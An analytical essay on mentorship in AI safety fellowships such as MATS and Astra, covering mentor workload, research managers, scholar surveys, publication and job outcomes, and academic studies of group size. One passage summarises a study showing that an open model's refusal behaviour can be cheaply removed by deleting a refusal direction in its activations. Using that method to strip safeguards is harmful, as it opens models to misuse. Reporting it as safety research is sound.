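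A large shared stream is very different from one person supervising 11 people. If 22 scholars worked in pairs on 11 projects, each of the 11 mentors could supervise one pair. MATS doesn't say how many scholars are in the Anthropic stream, so readers can't calculate the number per mentor from its description. Good results from the stream would therefore be weak evidence about whether Perez could supervise 11 people as well as he could supervise two.

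Pooling also means that the 11 mentors don't have to run separate admissions rounds, and that scholars can find out a project doesn't suit them before they commit to it. Scholars can choose between several researchers' ideas, which reduces the damage if one mentor is wrong about what matters. Mentors at the same company may still share blind spots, and pitches from other organisations would help with that.

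Sharing the work this way also has drawbacks. The trial week takes up a tenth of a ten-week programme, and applicants don't know who will supervise them. Co-mentoring can also use more senior time than it saves, because a one-hour meeting with two senior researchers takes two hours of their time. The project gets better advice, and someone can step in when the primary mentor is away, but the mentors can supervise more scholars only if the co-mentor reduces the primary mentor's work.

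### Help from less senior people

Less senior co-advisors and teammates can save a senior mentor more time and do checks that the mentor has no time for. Hughes and Perez say that reviewing each other's code has uncovered many bugs in their projects, and that a single bug can force a team to repeat days or weeks of experiments. But they recommend thorough reviews mainly for larger, longer projects. They put speed first in early exploration, which makes up about 75% of Perez's own work. A bug at that stage could still lead a team to abandon a good idea or spend months on a bad one.

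Research managers help in another way, and some of them have very large loads themselves. Henry Sleight was one of Perez's Astra fellows in 2024. He has also led a 30-person MATS programme in London, and Constellation says he has worked closely with MATS mentors at Anthropic. In *Hi, I'm Henry!*, Sleight describes managing Anthropic's own fellowship from Constellation and supervising more than 15 projects at once. An hour a week on each would take him at least 15 hours, which he can spend because this is his job. He has worked under Perez, so he can probably also predict many of Perez's objections.

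Astra divides the work in a similar way. Besides the weekly meetings, Constellation offered the cohort that began in January 2026 small-group sessions and office hours with its own staff. That cohort had 11 mentors for empirical research, five of them from Redwood Research, and Perez was not among them. The three from Anthropic and OpenAI took part through their companies' fellowships, which the companies run with Constellation. Peter Wallich, a senior manager at Constellation, supports fellows in both Astra and Anthropic's programme, according to MIT's *Peter Wallich*.

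Former scholars can also become mentors within a few years. Sara Price attended MATS in 2024 and is now one of the 11 mentors in the Anthropic stream. Aryan Bhatt was an Astra fellow under Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, and now runs a team at Redwood and mentors Astra fellows himself. Both can take on scholars who would otherwise compete for the time of someone like Perez.

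## What surveys, outcomes and critics say about light supervision

Critics who call light supervision thin may mean that scholars learn too little, or that nobody catches their mistakes. They may also mean that scholars carry out a mentor's ideas without learning to form their own, or that only people who hardly need a mentor benefit. These complaints need different evidence. For example, scholars' satisfaction is some evidence of good teaching, but almost no evidence that their code was correct.

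### The complaints and the replies

In a dispute on an online forum, one writer argued that few people can both teach others to generate and judge research ideas and spare enough time to do it. The writer thought most people need at least an hour of such teaching every other week, though a few learn exceptionally fast alone. A commenter disagreed that mentors are so scarce, arguing that programmes like MATS and Astra would not be so popular if they were, and that many researchers were eager to give 30 minutes a week.

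The two were closer than they sounded, since an hour every other week averages 30 minutes a week, and MATS tells scholars to expect at least an hour a week. The stronger objection was about how long the mentorship lasts. A PhD student has a supervisor for several years, and research taste probably takes years to develop. The commenter replied that they had never claimed MATS could replace a PhD, only that many people wanted to give and receive mentorship. That is fair, but demand for mentorship doesn't show that scholars learn enough from it.

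A scholar who meets a mentor for an hour a week for 12 weeks gets 12 hours of supervision, while a PhD student who meets a supervisor for an hour every other week for four years gets about 100. The gap is smaller for most scholars because they continue into the extension, which MATS estimates makes up around 60% of the time scholars spend in the programme. A scholar who kept meeting weekly through a 12-month extension would get 64 hours in total over about 15 months, but few will get that many because mentors usually meet scholars less often during the extension. Extra hours also can't fully make up for having fewer years, because scholars learn research taste partly by seeing how projects turn out.

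The best evidence for the complaint about mistakes comes from Nanda himself, who admits that he often doesn't read his scholars' code. Less senior mentors may check code more often. One junior MATS mentor told applicants that they were happy to review code, which some senior mentors might be too busy to do. MATS counts its alumni's papers and citations, but those counts don't measure how many of the papers contain serious errors.

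In another forum exchange, a defender of MATS agreed with a critic that mentors have come to care more about how well scholars execute research and less about how well they understand AI safety strategy, but considered this a good thing. Perez's weights, which give execution 70%, are consistent with this. A scholar who is still learning to run experiments may reasonably rely on a mentor's sense of direction for three months, but a programme that selects and rewards execution has to teach judgement later.

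One complaint is that light supervision helps only people who need little of it. This is similar to the employers' worry that three months cannot show who is independent. Seven mentors interviewed about the 2022 cohorts said their most promising scholars found other people to help them when they got stuck, which also saved the mentors time. Many other scholars wasted a lot of time trying to work things out alone. A weekly meeting works much better for scholars who find help elsewhere.

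MATS's main answer has been to give scholars a research manager. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who reviewed the winter 2023–24 cohort for MATS, describe a trial with Perez in autumn 2023. A research manager met each of his scholars every week to ask how the project was going, what was holding it up, what computing it needed and whether they had feedback for Perez, and then sent him a report. Perez thought these reports added "almost all of the value" of his own one-to-one check-ins.

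If he was right, scholars can get much of the personal attention they need from somebody whose time is less scarce. Scholars may also hide problems from a mentor who will help decide whether they can stay. A research manager asks every scholar about problems in a compulsory meeting, so scholars don't have to decide whether to ask for help. But 40% of mentors who worked with a research manager suggested that their manager could have had more research experience, so research managers were less able to replace advice about the research itself.

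### What scholars reported in 2024

The 63 scholars in the winter 2023–24 cohort rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average. 38% chose mentorship as the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the rest chose the other scholars in the cohort. This makes the hour with a mentor look less important, or at least suggests that many scholars would have lost more without their peers than without their mentor.

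The rating is also a poor test of an hour of supervision a week, because the median scholar's mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, and the average was three. Some scholars got much less. One said their mentor knew the project only at a high level. The scholar enjoyed the freedom but wanted the mentor to be more involved, and got help from another scholar and a research manager. Another scholar had weekly meetings of 20 to 30 minutes in the last two or three weeks, and spent most of that time giving updates.

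On a ten-point scale, scholars rated their own research taste an average of 1.35 points higher at the end of the programme than at the start. That is a little under half the distance between a 5, which meant that they could tell when they were stuck but might not find a better direction, and an 8, which meant that they could usually find and pursue good directions alone. They reported larger gains in technical skill (1.53 points) and knowledge of the field (1.93), as one would expect if taste takes longest to learn. There was no comparison group, so we don't know how much they would have gained from ten weeks of full-time research without a mentor.

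The median scholar estimated that research management had helped them accomplish 10% more. The median estimate of extra productive time was ten hours over the ten weeks, or one hour a week, which is only 2.5% of a 40-hour week. Research managers may have helped mainly by getting scholars to spend their time on better things, or the answers may just be rough guesses.

Mentors also reported drawbacks. Of those surveyed, 95% said an additional scholar would have taken time from their own projects, and 20% said it would have taken time from their other scholars. Far fewer mentors than expected found that the programme had advanced their research agenda. Rocket and colleagues attributed this mainly to first-time mentors hoping for more than was possible in ten weeks.

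### Forecasts, publications and jobs

Mentors also judged what 56 of these scholars would be likely to achieve within a year if they wanted to. They thought 43 (77%) could write a first-author paper at a top conference, 23 (41%) could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 9 (16%) could found a safety research organisation.

Later records suggest that the forecast for papers was too high. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, a 2026 analysis, tracked 51 people whose last cohort was this one. About two years later, only 33 of them (65%) had a publication of any kind. The tracker may have missed some papers, and some scholars may have preferred other work, but any publication is a much lower bar than a first-author paper at a top conference.

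The same data separate scholars who left after the research phase from those who continued into the extension:

| Cohort | Published, left after research phase | Published, continued into extension |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

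In every cohort, scholars who stayed for the extension were more likely to publish. This fits the complaint that three months is too short but doesn't prove it, because MATS chose people for the extension partly on their mentors' endorsements, so the stronger scholars got the extra time. The lower figures for Summer 2025 mean little, since those scholars have had less time to publish.

The forecast about jobs also looks optimistic. About five months after the 2024 extension ended, MATS followed up with the 36 scholars who had continued into it, and 18 replied. Of these, 61% were working full-time on AI safety and three people (17%) had no job. Most of the scholars had aimed for a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced AI models). MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one and did, although one person took a technical job outside safety at such a company.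 The sample is small, but MATS had selected these scholars twice.

The figures for all alumni are better. In its announcement for the round that closed in September 2026, MATS counted 631 alumni and reported that 75% of those who had graduated before 2026 worked in AI safety or security. It put the share who had co-founded safety startups at 10%. In January 2026, MATS had reported that about 80% worked in the field. It also reported that its latest cohort rated the programme 9.4 out of 10 on average. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* lists over 220 papers with more than 19,000 citations.

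People apply to MATS because they want to work in AI safety, and many would have entered the field without it, so the alumni's own views of what helped them are more informative. In a MATS survey from the third quarter of 2025, 32 of the 123 respondents said that improved research or technical skill had helped them, 30 said a stronger CV, 24 said professional connections and 21 said a reference from their mentor. A busy, well-known mentor can provide a reference and introductions in very little time, so a mentorship can help alumni's careers even if it taught them little. The survey was voluntary and probably drew the more successful alumni.

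In an earlier survey, alumni reported more directly what difference the programme had made. According to MATS, 10% said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Only 8% said it had made the quality of their publication "much higher". Even by their own account, most alumni saw only a modest effect on their papers.

### Nanda's record

In August 2025 Nanda reported that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 MATS papers. He also reported 15 papers at top conferences, though many of the MATS papers were too recent to have finished peer review. Seven former scholars were doing interpretability research at frontier labs, and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. He has since taken on about ten more scholars.

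Some of this work has been influential. One paper showed that anyone could cheaply remove an openly available language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. The method finds a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusal and deletes it. Nanda says the paper led to projects at several frontier labs, including a paper from Meta on how to fix the weakness.

Nanda's scholars also seem to write more papers than most. Thirty papers for 50 people is 0.6 per person, while MATS's January 2026 totals of about 160 papers and 500 participants give 0.32. Excluding his scholars and their papers lowers the MATS figure to about 0.29, or half his rate. The comparison is crude because the counts come from different dates and interpretability experiments are often quick. Still, it suggests that a large stream can produce a lot of research.

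It is weaker evidence that Nanda's supervision caused the difference. He had already watched these people do research for weeks before he accepted them. In general,

observed difference = effect of supervision + difference that would have existed anyway

Suppose 80% of accepted candidates publish and 50% of rejected ones do. Supervision added only five percentage points if 75% of the accepted candidates would have published without the mentor, but 30 points if 50% would have. The publication records would be the same in both cases.

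The best comparison would be with people who just missed a place. In the Summer 2025 round, Nanda helped eight to ten candidates who did not reach the research phase write papers based on their sprint projects. Five candidates found other MATS mentors. If that round was roughly the size of the next one, about 24 people missed out, and a third or more of them wrote a paper with his help. Some of the scholars he accepted could probably also have written a paper without the 12-week research phase.

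But these near-misses still had five weeks in the exploration phase and then Nanda's help with the paper, and he may have chosen the projects he thought most promising. Their cases show that a candidate can benefit from even less of his time, but not what would have happened with none. Nanda could learn more by also tracking the candidates he didn't help and comparing the quality of all the papers.

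MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* gives a better idea of what Nanda's selection process adds. It looked at 23 of his trainees who were also in the programme's ordinary Summer 2026 admissions process. Thirteen of them (57%) were ranked by at least one stream, compared with 19% of all applicants who reached the final stage for empirical research. MATS's own scoring had put 14 of the 23 below its cut-off, yet streams ranked eight of those 14. Either Nanda's task measured ability that the scoring missed, or the candidates had improved during the exploration phase. However, some of the 13 may have been ranked by Nanda himself, in which case the figures partly show only that he liked people he had already picked.

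### Selection and stream size

The programme's ordinary application data do not identify people who can manage with light supervision very well. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that these data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their scholars in three cohorts. The coding test that MATS introduced at Perez's suggestion predicted who got in, but *MATS fellow selection* reports that it had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings.

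Selection may still have a sizeable effect on outcomes, because the analysis covers only people who got in and leaves out the weakest applicants. A test can be useful for turning down people who can't program and still be useless for ranking those who can. Mentors' ratings are also a crude measure. Mentors score each scholar on four qualities, but a single overall impression accounts for 60% to 70% of the variation in the scores.

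None of these surveys and alumni figures compares large streams with small ones, which would be the most direct evidence on how many scholars a mentor can supervise. Even that comparison could mislead, because MATS has set the number of scholars per mentor partly by advisers' ratings and, for returning mentors, also by ratings from research managers and past scholars. If the best mentors get the largest streams, their scholars may do well despite getting less attention.

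MATS could avoid this problem by comparing each mentor's results across cohorts in which they supervised different numbers of scholars, especially where funding determined the number. In winter 2023–24, for instance, most mentors got fewer scholars than they had requested because funding was short. Each mentor would still have few scholars, so MATS would have to combine data from many mentors and several years.

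### Large and small groups in universities

Universities have supervised researchers for much longer, and their records allow larger comparisons. *Academic mentees thrive in big groups, but survive in small groups* (Yanmeng Xing and colleagues, 2022) linked mentorship records to the publications of mentors and mentees. Mentees from larger groups were less likely to stay in academia, but those who stayed performed better than those who stayed from smaller groups. Mentees of more productive mentors were also less likely to stay.

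Supporters of large streams can cite the success of those who stayed, and critics can cite the number who left. The two findings may have the same cause. If a large group drives out its weaker members, the average performance of those who remain rises even if nobody has learned more. Large groups may also attract more ambitious students. Leaving academia is not necessarily a failure, particularly in fields where companies do much of the best research.

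An older study, *The role of mentorship in protégé performance* (Dean Malmgren, Julio Ottino and Luís Amaral, 2010), instead measured success by how many students a mentor's students went on to train. Among mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960, those whose mentors trained few students over their careers went on to train 37% more students than expected. When mentors trained many, their students from the first third of their careers went on to train 29% more than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer. The number of students a mentor trained cannot be the whole explanation, because the same prolific mentors had both good and bad results. Older mentors may have been busier or further from new research, but the records don't include how much time they gave each student.

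These results apply only loosely to MATS. PhD students depend on one supervisor for years, often for funding and permission to graduate, while MATS scholars depend on a mentor for much less time and have often done research before. Early twentieth-century mathematicians also worked very differently from pairs of scholars who can run several experiments in a day. A programme could still count the people who leave, as Xing and colleagues did. For a large stream, that would mean following everyone who started in it, including those who never finished a paper and those who stopped answering surveys.
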